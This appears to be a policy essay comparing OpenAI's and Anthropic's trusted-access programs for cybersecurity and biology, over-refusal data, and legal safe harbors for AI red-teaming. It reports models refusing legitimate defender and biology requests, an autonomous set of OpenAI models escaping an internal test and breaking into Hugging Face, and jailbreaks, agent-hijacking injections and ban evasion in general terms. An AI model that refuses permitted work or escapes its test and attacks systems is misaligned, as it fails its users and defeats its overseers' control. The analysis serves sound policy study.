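The two companies' tiers give individuals different access, although they look similar. Anthropic includes its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models in every tier and varies how much it relaxes their safeguards. At OpenAI, an individual with Daybreak Blue gets looser safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and some other models, but not on the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Looser safeguards on those two require Daybreak Red, which individuals can't apply for, although OpenAI has made a few exceptions. OpenAI first offered its latest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to only a limited number of Red customers (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*).

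Neither company has published enough figures to measure uptake. OpenAI's figure of thousands of individuals described a plan, and Anthropic's "high demand" could mean many applicants or few reviewers. Still, demand is clearly far higher than for the Justice Department's bribery opinions, probably because the models may refuse to help unapproved users.

### From describing a project to proving who you are

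Until October, an approval from Anthropic looked more like a ruling. A Fintable employee received one on September 2, 2026, and the text is public. In the letter, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had adjusted the safeguards "to allow for the cyber use cases you described". The approval applied to a single account, and Anthropic reserved the right to narrow or revoke it if the activity went beyond those uses. A private letter ruling similarly protects only the transaction that the taxpayer described.

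However, the letter left the applicant technically able to do more than they were permitted to do. Under its terms, dual-use activities such as basic penetration testing would no longer be blocked by default. The applicant's description of their work was a promise that the software did not enforce, so someone who had described one kind of test could probably get help with another, and only Anthropic's monitoring would reveal it.

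Under the October tiers, permission covers a class of work. Applicants still describe what they do, but Anthropic now uses the description mainly to decide which tier they belong in. Anthropic tells approved users who are blocked to check that the work "falls within your tier". A firm with Red Team Access can move from one authorized test to the next without asking again, which is far more practical for a firm that runs a hundred tests a year and spares Anthropic from reviewing a hundred nearly identical plans.

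OpenAI has based clearance on users' identity from the beginning. It argued in February that requests such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" don't reveal their purpose, and that restricting them hinders honest work, so it checks the person instead. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) adds that the company will use "clear, objective criteria" and increasingly automate its decisions, because it doesn't think it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

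The present criteria don't fully meet that standard. A passport check is objective, but judging who can strengthen the "ecosystem" is subjective and favors applicants who are already prominent. OpenAI's published safety framework doesn't help much either because, as The Next Web observed, it governs how capable a model may be but doesn't cover who gets access to it.

Anthropic has been more open about which firms it is reluctant to approve. In the earlier October version of its help page, it said it considers whether a firm's main business is defense, whether it can confirm what the firm does, and whether a government could compel the firm to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass the capability on. Because these criteria concern the applicant's circumstances, a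 firm could meet every technical requirement, plan only lawful tests, and still be turned down because of where it operates.

### Whether this is still a ruling on a gray-zone use

The researcher with the medical device could apply to both companies as an individual and get Defense Access and Daybreak Blue. Defense Access covers vulnerability "validation", which sounds like confirming a suspected flaw. But confirming a flaw may require a working exploit, and exploit development belongs to Red Team Access. Anthropic's usage policy also treats medical devices as critical infrastructure, and authorized testing of critical infrastructure belongs to Specialized Access. The researcher could be approved within two days and still not know whether the planned test is permitted.

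Approval also doesn't settle whether the user has consent to test a system. OpenAI states that Daybreak does not authorize activity outside systems the user owns or has explicit permission to test. Neither company says in its approval whether owning a second-hand unit is enough.

The programs address purpose, since a verified name, a work history and continued monitoring make it less likely that the requester is an attacker. I would call these approvals rulings on whether a person can generally be trusted with a class of work, which makes them closer to security clearances than to advisory opinions. They resolve cases where the only doubt was about the requester. When the rule itself is vague, it remains unclear what is allowed, and the approval may appear to cover more than it does.

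On its troubleshooting page, OpenAI lists requests that seem "too ambiguous to safely complete" among the reasons approved users still see safety messages. An advance ruling would be most useful for these gray-zone requests. Approved OpenAI users can report a block that looks wrong, and Anthropic's September letter offered a form for the same purpose. But these channels open after the model has refused, and Anthropic's form was for reviewing a specific block and improving the safeguards. Neither company offers to answer questions about a project before the work begins.

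The tier descriptions partly serve as a general rule, because anybody can read them and learn, without applying, that Anthropic classes malware analysis as defense and exploit development as red teaming. But they leave gaps. In its September letter, Anthropic said the program would never unblock command-and-control infrastructure, the servers that attackers use to direct machines they have taken over. The October page allows "adversary emulation" and "offensive tool development" in the Red Team tier, and its list of activities prohibited in every tier omits command-and-control. Since that list gives only examples, a professional red team can't tell from it whether the ban has ended.

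Individual decisions remain private unless the recipient publishes them, as happened with the Fintable letter. Neither company publishes a register of approvals and refusals, even a redacted one, so outsiders can't check whether two similar firms got the same answer. There is no equivalent of Burke's analysis of SEC letters, and nobody outside the companies has the data to produce one.

### Refusal and withdrawal

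Anthropic lets a refused applicant try again after seven days, and suggests doing so if something has changed or the applicant has better evidence. In the meantime, the applicant keeps access to the ordinary models and any lower tier they qualified for. A refused applicant therefore loses little, which should encourage honest people to apply. Allowing reapplication also gives dishonest people repeated attempts, though identity checks limit how much they can gain.

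OpenAI explains less about its decisions. If an individual fails verification, they can try again only if the system offers another attempt. Support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. This secrecy makes it harder for dishonest applicants to prepare, but an honest applicant whose documents the system misread also gets no explanation and has nobody to appeal to. OpenAI could protect its methods and still tell people which general requirement they failed, such as identity, location or type of work.

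Both companies can also revoke approval. At OpenAI, an individual can lose access for reasons unrelated to how they use the model, such as removing their security key. Fixing the problem doesn't automatically restore access. Someone who lost it over account security has to verify their identity again, and OpenAI may refuse the new application.

In August 2026, five researchers told the news site TechCrunch that they had lost access to OpenAI's program. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*, a summary of that coverage, reports that OpenAI told one of them the loss was "an issue on our end" and asked those affected to verify their identity again. The available evidence points to an error, although the loss looked like a deliberate crackdown because it came in the same week that OpenAI paused some of its model training over security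 concerns.

OpenAI's help page probably describes the same episode. The company says it corrected a technical problem in its verification process and removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts, and it apologized for the disruption. This wording suggests that the faulty process had let people through without a proper check. If so, asking them to verify again was reasonable. But OpenAI reviews their new applications under its current requirements and doesn't guarantee approval, which seems harder to defend. A researcher who qualified in the spring could be turned down in the autumn because of the company's own mistake.

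Losing access can also leave a project unfinished. A provider could let affected users finish work in progress under closer monitoring while it rechecks them.

### How often safeguards block defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of over-blocking. It analyzed 2,390 requests that teams had sent to AI models at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where students protect live systems from professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, all of which had a legitimate purpose.

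Models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off weak points before an attacker finds them), 34.3% of requests about malware analysis, and none about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests.

The model refused 21.8% of student requests that mentioned authorization, compared with 11.6% of those that didn't. Part of this gap may exist because people explain themselves more when a request sounds alarming, but a follow-up test by Campbell and colleagues suggests that the claims themselves also made refusal more likely. Such claims warrant some suspicion because an attacker can make them just as easily. This is a strong argument for access programs, which replace unverified claims with evidence that somebody has checked.

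The study's numbers are out of date because its three models all date from 2024. The most cautious model refused about three times as often as the least cautious. The study also counted vague, unhelpful answers as refusals, and used automatic pattern matching to find them. It is a good guide to which tasks refusals affect most, but not to how often a model refuses a defender at the end of 2026.

More recent figures come from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which acknowledges that the company's safeguards can block legitimate work. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of advanced security requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. Of the two specialized models in Daybreak Red, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0%.

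Approval for Daybreak Blue made almost no difference for this kind of work. Blue access removed the external filters, but the model itself had also learned to refuse such requests. This may not be a fault, since OpenAI intends Blue for more routine defense and the test didn't measure how well it serves that purpose. OpenAI also wrote the requests, and we don't know what share of them a real defender would need to send. Still, the test shows that an approval can mean little to an applicant who doesn't know which refusals it removes.

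People who had passed the vetting also complained. OpenAI says security researchers met persistent refusals with GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model it had built to refuse less. Axios reported in April that some of OpenAI's security partners had found that earlier models sometimes refused dual-use questions. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* described high refusal rates as common across the leading models. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* summarizes reporting that vetting and safeguards were hindering both defenders and researchers who study attacks. None of these accounts includes a count, so they show that the problem was widespread enough to draw complaints but not how large it was.

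### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. To find out what the system had done, the company's security team had to review a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent the material to leading commercial models, but it was full of real attack commands, so the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days.

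According to Fortune (2026), the company later said that Anthropic's Opus and Fable were the models that had refused much of the work. By then, the attacker had also been identified as a combination of OpenAI models, which had escaped from an internal test.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, because hosted models may refuse to help and because running the model locally kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. For the second reason, some defenders would probably run a model locally even if the commercial models helped with everything. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

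Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, argued that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way past the safeguards, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. But OpenAI's program had been running since February and covered uses including malware analysis. If a professional in the field didn't think of it as a path for responders, many others probably didn't either, and an access program can't help people who don't know about it or don't believe it is for them.

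The existing approval process was also badly suited to emergencies. Even Anthropic's present target of two days is too slow for a team that needs an answer within hours, so responders have to get approved before an incident, when applying seems least urgent. Providers could invite organizations that run important infrastructure to enroll in advance, or offer a temporary approval that a person reviews within the hour and expires after the incident.

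All of this evidence concerns blocking rather than chilling, in which researchers drop projects because they fear losing their accounts. Nobody has published a count of such researchers or compared their numbers before and after the access programs opened. The programs may well reduce chilling, since an approved researcher has less reason to fear a ban, but there is no evidence yet that they have.

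Applying may also create a new worry about how data is used. In late October OpenAI told members that it would use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even for people who had opted out of sharing. Johnson reports that this angered users who thought their work would help train a competitor. Matin replied that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. Whatever OpenAI intended, a researcher working on an undisclosed vulnerability has reason to care who reads the session. The Hugging Face team solved that problem by keeping its data on its own systems.

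### Misuse by approved users

There is no public evidence that anyone approved by either program has used it for an attack. The companies also haven't published how many members they removed for misuse or how many attackers their vetting turned away. The lack of evidence is mildly reassuring at best, because the programs are less than a year old, the companies hold the records, and a careful attacker would hide the harmful part of a project. The faulty verification process is the nearest thing to a sign of false approvals, but OpenAI did not say in its notice how many accounts were affected, and it did not report any harm.

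It is equally hard to say how much misuse the restrictions on everyone else prevent. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Anthropic's Fable model and found no risks beyond those of other publicly available models, including Chinese ones, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). If he is right, an attacker whom Anthropic refuses can use another model. Restricting access probably matters more for the specialized models, which OpenAI reports can find serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems.

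Vetting people also doesn't protect against misalignment, meaning that the model itself may do something its user didn't want. OpenAI warned in August that models with fewer safeguards carry added risks from both misalignment and misuse. The break-in at Hugging Face did not require a malicious person. An honest security firm could ask a permissive model to test the firm's network, and the model could go on to attack somebody else's.

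OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of that incident so it would stay within the systems its user names. The model also checks in with OpenAI more often when asked for high-risk actions. These measures address a risk that no identity check can detect. They would also make it easier to limit an approval to a described project, because a model that reliably stays within the named systems could enforce the limits that Anthropic left to monitoring in its September letter.

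### When the government takes the model away

A provider that promises to relax its safeguards can't guarantee that the model will stay available. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, as Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* reports. On June 12 the US Commerce Department issued an export-control letter that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the stronger Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by taking both models offline. OODA Loop's summary attributes the order at least partly to a report that users could get around the models' safeguards.

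The shutdown lasted 18 days for most customers. On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The same day, OpenAI said it would offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved. The company called this a temporary step and said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

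No approval from Anthropic could have protected a researcher from this order. It didn't accuse any user of misconduct, so a clean record and a verified identity didn't help. Apple's Irish tax rulings had similarly failed to protect it from an authority other than the one that issued them.

Anthropic now reviews applicants for its highest tier together with the US government. This may make approvals more likely to last, since the government, which could cut off access, has already reviewed the applicant. But security teams, particularly those outside the United States, must satisfy the government as well as Anthropic, with no deadline for an answer.

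## Clearance for biological research

The cybersecurity programs clear a person or firm for a whole class of work. Since 2015, American research institutions have had to judge risky biological experiments one at a time, before the work begins. OpenAI and Anthropic now run access programs for biologists too, and these mostly judge the institution or the researcher.

### Review of individual experiments

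The American rules grew out of a dispute over two papers on how bird flu might spread between mammals. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that journals leave out the details of the methods. In March 2012, after the authors revised the papers, the panel recommended publishing both in full, unanimously for one and by 12–6 for the other. The experiments were already finished, so the panel could advise only on publication.

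Later government rules moved the decision earlier. From 2015, institutions had to review any project that used one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and might produce one of seven listed effects, such as making a disease harder to treat. A May 2024 policy covered many more pathogens and nine effects. It also set stricter terms for work that might make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic.

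Under the 2024 policy, researchers first check their own proposals against the lists. If a proposal matches, a committee at the institution decides whether someone could directly misapply the work to cause serious harm. If so, the institution writes a plan to reduce the risk, and the federal agency funding the work must approve it. The plan might require tighter laboratory security, a safer strain or regular progress checks. The federal department must also review projects in the pandemic category before they receive funding.

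The institution has a stake in the answer because it shares in the grant. Luxembourg's tax office had a similar stake when it approved rulings that brought in revenue. The funding agency's approval partly addresses this conflict of interest, but the agency only hears about projects that the researcher and the committee have flagged.

The 2024 policy took effect on May 6, 2025. A day earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it. The order also paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning certain experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The office missed its deadline, so institutions had to apply rules the government had already decided to change. Even if the policy is replaced, its design is still a useful model for reviewing research experiment by experiment.

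Funders outside the US government also review projects. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, advises funders to screen proposals for accidents, deliberate misuse and dangerous information. It recommends screening only shortlisted proposals, after the scientific review, so that funders don't spend effort on projects they would reject anyway. Wellcome, a British charity, requires the researchers it funds to keep reassessing the risk during the project, under its *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy*. They must report significant changes, near misses and unexpected high-risk results to both Wellcome and their oversight committee.

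The bird flu votes give some idea of how hard it is to classify such work consistently. In the second vote, a third of the experts disagreed with the rest after reading the same paper. The panel's change of mind between votes isn't good evidence of inconsistency, since the papers had changed. Local committees make similar judgments separately, so two universities could easily classify the same experiment differently without finding out.

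Review can also influence which projects researchers choose. A lab may switch to a harmless relative of a pathogen to avoid months of paperwork, which is a good result if the safer experiment answers the same question. Sudden rule changes probably do more damage. The government paused funding for some research on influenza, SARS and MERS from October 2014 until December 2017. Officials exempted some projects, but a young scientist choosing a specialty couldn't count on an exemption.

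### What OpenAI asks of an institution

OpenAI has several programs for biologists, and *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* has the most detailed terms. Applicants must be able to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to sign for their organization, and the research must fit the organization's mission.

The organization also promises to give staff a way to report misconduct, regularly check who has access, run background checks where appropriate, and name a person to watch for insider threats. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects that someone has misused the access. If someone breaks the terms and the research leads to a third-party claim as a result, the organization generally has to cover OpenAI's costs.

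Approval covers only "institutionally authorized" research of the kind described in the application. Because that description limits what the customer may do, the approval is closer to an advance ruling than OpenAI's cybersecurity clearance is. But the permitted categories include "laboratory research support" and "biological data analysis", so a short description could cover most of the work in a biology department.

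The organization has to tell OpenAI immediately, in writing, if anything on the form stops being accurate. Failing to do so or giving false information is a material breach of contract. The duty is sensible, given how long the health inspector general's opinion for Caring Voice Coalition stayed in force, but it depends on the honesty of the organization, which has the most to lose from reporting.

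OpenAI's duty is also narrower than Wellcome's in one respect. If an experiment turns out to be more dangerous than expected, a Wellcome researcher must report it, but an OpenAI customer might not have to, provided the form still describes the organization and its research correctly.

| Program | Who can get access | What approval gives them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organizations | Use of its mainline models for approved biological research |
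| OpenAI: Life Science Research Special Access Program | Select institutions with service agreements | More detailed answers on dual-use topics |
| OpenAI: Rosalind Biodefense | Qualified teams building defenses against biological threats | Sponsored use of GPT‑Rosalind, a model built for the life sciences |
| OpenAI: GPT‑Rosalind for governments | Select US government and allied partners | GPT‑Rosalind for public health and biodefense |
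| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted researchers, by invitation as of September 2026 | Reduced biology safeguards |

According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, even after approval the models still refuse requests associated with weapons or other acute risks, and the usage policy still applies. Institutions request access through their account representative, so it's hard to see how anyone who isn't already a customer would get in.

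OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* invites qualified applicants from anywhere in the world, including academic and nonprofit teams, but its government track is open only to the United States and its allies. The first organizations it supported include Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which helps laboratories and suppliers catch dangerous DNA orders.

### Anthropic's invitation-only program

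IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two models as the same underlying system with different safeguards. Vetted researchers can get reduced biology safeguards through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which was still invitation-only on September 5. Security teams, by contrast, can apply for one of three tiers, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

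An invitation-only program can't give most people an advance ruling, because they have no way to ask for one. It may be a reasonable start, since Anthropic can choose laboratories it already knows and learn from a small number of mistakes. But a biologist who hasn't been invited can't tell whether Anthropic would refuse them or has never heard of them.

Anthropic does review individual biology projects when scientists apply for free credits to use its models. It puts the projects through a biosecurity assessment to check that the work wouldn't speed up harmful applications. The rules for the credits also exclude some countries. These rules don't govern the verification program, so a project can pass the assessment and still be subject to the ordinary safeguards.

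### How much ordinary biology the safeguards block

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards blocked almost all biology questions. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company knowingly accepted many false positives after its own tests found that the model could give someone trying to make a biological weapon "significant uplift". Blocked questions went to Opus 5, an older and less capable model, in what Anthropic calls a fallback.

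In August Anthropic rewrote the rules that its automated filters use to separate ordinary biology from dangerous work. It reported that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. If people asked much the same questions before and after the change, about 85% of the earlier fallbacks were false denials by Anthropic's later standard, because they involved questions it later decided Fable could answer.

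The figure doesn't show how often biologists still get blocked. If the filters diverted 95% of biology questions before the rewrite, they would still divert about 14% now; if they diverted 20%, they would now divert 3%. The figure is also an average across fields that differ widely. Questions about symptoms and lab results now get through far more often, but Anthropic still restricts dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

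After the rewrite, students and patients got better answers to ordinary questions without applying for anything, and Anthropic didn't have to vet them. No access program could have achieved this with so little work. Individual approval makes more sense for the virologists whom the new rule still blocks, but they needed an invitation to get it.

A fallback to another model does less harm than a refusal, because the user still gets a reply. But it can be awkward in research if an analysis combines output from two models. IntuitionLabs advises scientists to record the exact model, the time and every fallback, so that others can reproduce the work.

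OpenAI has published less information that helps measure the problem. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work, which confirms that false denials happen but doesn't show how often.

### Researchers without an institutional account

Complaints provide some evidence, though they can't show how often researchers are blocked. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one researcher describes leaving the coding agent Codex to work overnight before a deadline, only for it to stop and display a notice about biological risk. A virologist in Taiwan was blocked when asking about the acidity of infected cells. Someone with a finished manuscript couldn't get it proofread.

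These posts come from people annoyed enough to write them, and nobody checked their claims. But several make the same objection, that they use personal accounts and can't apply for trusted access as individuals. The virologist's university has no institutional account and no budget for one. A PhD student in the United States, whose department pays for their personal account, estimates that the safeguards limit half of their work.

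OpenAI says it requires an institution because the extra information helps it recognize "credible, well-governed life-sciences users". This is largely persuasive, because a university can investigate misconduct, suspend a researcher and lock a laboratory, and a passport check provides none of these controls. A university also has money to pay for damage. The risk of an epidemic would also explain why both companies are stricter about biology than about cybersecurity, where individuals can get the lower tiers.

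A researcher can have scientific oversight without having a contract with OpenAI. The virologist in Taiwan works at a university, which may well have a biosafety committee that reviews their experiments, but they lack an organization willing to sign the terms. The university could presumably apply, since OpenAI's application form accepts organizations that have no existing account. Somebody with authority would still have to commit the university to the security controls and the liability.

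That effort is much easier to justify for a large group. If an application takes 40 hours of staff time, that is 24 minutes per user for a department with 100 users, but a full week of staff time for a lone virologist. The university also bears the liability, while the virologist gets most of the benefit. A requirement that looks neutral therefore favors large, rich institutions, even if OpenAI would approve both applicants.

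Anthropic already verifies scientists on a smaller scale. Its *Claude Team plan for scientists* costs nothing to start and has a minimum of one seat. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the head of a laboratory at an academic or nonprofit institution can complete the verification and then add the other members. So checking a small laboratory is feasible. But the plan didn't relax the biology safeguards. In August 2026, biologists and chemists still had to use the Opus models for professional questions that Fable blocked.

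The PhD student proposes that OpenAI verify individuals once a year, using a background check, proof that they work in biology, their publications and a questionnaire. This would stop most impostors, but it would favor people with publications, and the student concedes that background checks are harder outside the United States. The bigger weakness is that the scheme leaves nobody nearby to notice if a verified person starts doing something dangerous.

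A provider could get much of that protection by asking the researcher's supervisor or biosafety committee to countersign the application and report concerns. The university wouldn't have to buy anything or accept open-ended liability. Committees might refuse to vouch for work they haven't reviewed, but the provider would at least learn something about the project from the refusal. Scientists without an institution would still be left out, and I don't see an easy way to clear them for the riskiest work.

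The harm of excluding people also depends on what they use instead. The virologist wrote that the policy was forcing them to switch to other AI services, and a diabetes researcher planned to go back to Claude. Others may move to a privately run model that no provider can monitor, so exclusion improves safety less than one would expect from the number of refusals.

### Judging the experiment or the institution

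An approved institution can employ a dangerous person. The FBI concluded in 2010 that the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, was a scientist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory. That laboratory would have passed almost any check of its credentials. OpenAI's demand for insider-risk controls addresses this problem, but the institution itself has to carry them out.

Reviewing experiments has the opposite weakness, since a committee can examine a hazardous plan in detail and still know little about the person behind it. The committee also reviews only what the rules require. The American lists concern work with particular pathogens and toxins, but biologists do much of their work with AI models before anyone touches a sample. The 2024 policy encouraged institutions to oversee purely computational work but did not require it.

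OpenAI's terms effectively join the two systems by permitting only research that the institution has authorized. OpenAI decides whether to trust the university, then leaves it to decide which experiments go ahead. This would work well if every risky project reached a committee, but a project that exists only on a computer may never reach one. OpenAI could then be relying on a review that didn't take place.

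Asking every approved laboratory to submit every project would close that gap but create a lot of unnecessary work, since most biology poses no special risk. A provider could reduce this work by adapting the sequence that NTI recommends to funders. It could approve the institution first, then ask about a particular project only when its requests reach the most sensitive topics. It could then require the committee's written decision and relax the safeguards for that project alone.

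A biosafety committee would need to see what the researcher plans to ask the model and what will happen in the laboratory. Many committees probably lack the expertise to judge the planned use of the model. The provider knows more about what its model can do but can't inspect the laboratory, so neither could give a sound answer without information from the other.

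## Safe harbors for research on AI models

An access program that relaxes a model's safeguards can help a virologist, but it does little for people who test models for flaws. A researcher who studies how attackers get around the safeguards, for example, needs them switched on. Testers mostly need to know that the provider won't close their accounts or sue them. A safe harbor could promise this to everyone who meets its conditions.

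### The 2024 proposal

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven AI companies for *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They found that terms of service prohibited much of the research that exposes flaws, including jailbreaking (prompting a model to produce what its safeguards should block). The terms also let companies close accounts without giving reasons or hearing an appeal. The researchers could find an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

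They knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at those three companies and at Anthropic, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. The case they do describe is that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the proposal, who reported that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem. Midjourney suspended Southen repeatedly, without warning or explanation.

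The rest of the evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. Many researchers wait to see what others get away with and then copy it, so informal precedents form without any ruling. Some study milder problems than they otherwise would, or share their findings only with close contacts. Much of the research uses Meta's Llama models, partly because researchers can download them and don't risk losing an account.

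Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that these discussions left out people who had decided not to do such research at all. Chilling affects these people most, so the discussions show how researchers adapt to the risk but not how many give up. A study of jailbreak prompts, described in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), provides firmer evidence of a smaller effect. The researchers left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of their main experiment, partly because repeated attempts led to account suspensions.

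The proposal has a legal part and a technical part, because a company can punish a researcher in court or by closing an account. Under the legal safe harbor, the company promises not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. It treats their work as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, and waives any of its own terms that forbid the work. In return, researchers report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days) and stay away from other people's data. The company can't be the sole judge of good faith, since researchers could hardly rely on a promise it could interpret as it liked. A prosecutor could still bring charges even if the company kept its promise.

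The technical safe harbor protects accounts. A trusted body such as a university could decide in advance which researchers get protected access, and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, an independent reviewer could hear appeals after a suspension. Longpre and colleagues also sketch a combination of the two:

1. The researcher registers a plan before starting, with their name, affiliation, timeline and the sensitive topics they will test.
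2. If the company's systems flag the account, staff look for a registration. If there is none, they can suspend the account.
3. If there is one, staff check that the researcher belongs to a recognized institution, that the flagged activity fits the plan, and that the researcher has followed the disclosure rules.
4. If the company still has concerns, it can suspend the account and explain why to the researcher's institution.
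5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer and with a decision within about 30 days.

Researchers who register a plan can start work without waiting for an answer, unlike those who ask for a ruling. Registration also creates a dated record that makes a later claim of good faith easier to check. But the affiliation test could exclude many independent researchers, possibly including Southen.

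### What providers have adopted

By late 2026, providers had adopted much of the legal part of the proposal for ordinary security research, but little of it for research on how models behave. OpenAI moved first, extending its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" in January 2024 after reading a draft of the proposal. Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. OpenAI's current disclosure page contains no safe harbor and refers researchers to the bug bounty rules.

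In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) began accepting reports of some safety flaws under a new bug bounty. For example, researchers can report that an attacker's planted text hijacks a user's AI agent at least half the time. The program excludes jailbreaks, except in occasional private campaigns that researchers must apply to join, on subjects such as biological risk.

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) promises not to sue over security research that is in good faith "in our sole determination", the kind of wording the 2024 proposal objected to. It excludes adversarial testing of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's May 2026 bug bounty policy keeps the same wording and puts jailbreaks out of scope. The company invites people to report jailbreaks by email, but it doesn't promise to take no action against the accounts used to produce them.

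The May policy has two features like those of a good ruling system. If Anthropic changes the policy, the old terms still apply to flaws that researchers have already reported. Researchers can also write to ask whether their work fits the guidelines. This second feature comes close to an advance ruling on research into Anthropic's own systems, but the company sets no deadline for replying and doesn't say that its replies are binding.

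In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounty programs for others, launched a more generous, standardized safe harbor for AI research. It covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and HackerOne says a company that adopts it should neither decide alone what counts as good faith nor withdraw protection retroactively. Adoption is optional and doesn't expand the list of systems that researchers may test. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control of outside testing. OpenAI, for example, picks the members of its testing network, some of whom work as little as five to ten hours a year.

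None of these policies gives an independent reviewer a say in account suspensions. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, and later changes haven't filled this gap.

### What the Copyright Office decided

Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The government considers exemptions every three years. In the round that ended in 2024, a petitioner requested an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, and several academics wanted it to cover research on harmful outputs in general. NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency, supported enabling such research.

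The head of the Copyright Office recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress accepted the recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The office thought the research was valuable and probably a fair use of any copyrighted material. But it concluded that companies' control of their own platforms was the real obstacle, so an exemption would not help. In support, it quoted Longpre and colleagues' own statement that legal safe harbors don't prevent account suspensions.

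To reach that conclusion, the U.S. Copyright Office had to work out whether common research methods broke section 1201 at all. It found that they probably didn't:

- **New accounts.** A researcher who opens another account after a ban is still using valid login details, and most district courts have held that this isn't circumvention.
- **Rate limits.** A researcher who spaces out requests to stay under a limit is complying with it.
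- **Jailbreak prompts.** Safeguards don't control access to a work in the sense the law requires, because a nearly endless variety of other prompts will pass through them.

Researchers therefore gained something even though the office refused the exemption. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy wrote that they had "cause to celebrate", in a post co-written by Harley Geiger, who had argued the council's case. Researchers threatened with a lawsuit under section 1201 can now cite the office's reasoning, but they have no exemption to rely on, and a court could disagree with the office.

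In its decision, the office considered only models that companies host online, and it described parts of the evidence as thin. Breaking into a login system could still violate section 1201, as could breaking encryption for non-security research. The office added that it was not approving the use of new accounts to evade bans, which may still breach a contract. The decision also did not change the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

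Since 2022, Justice Department policy has been that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under that act. It is unclear whether the policy covers someone who tests a model for racial bias, since bias may not count as a security flaw. After the copyright decision, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy reported that the department was exploring protection for people who disclose AI flaws. By January 2026, the department had issued no further guidance, according to CyberScoop.

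*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from the research-protection project Disclose.io, found no safe harbor for AI-assisted security research in any of the ten state bills it examined. The bills regulate developers but can still affect researchers. Michigan's bill, for example, would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks that a model assists, which would give them a reason to block ambiguous requests. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, supports requiring providers to offer safe harbors.

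### Account bans and appeals

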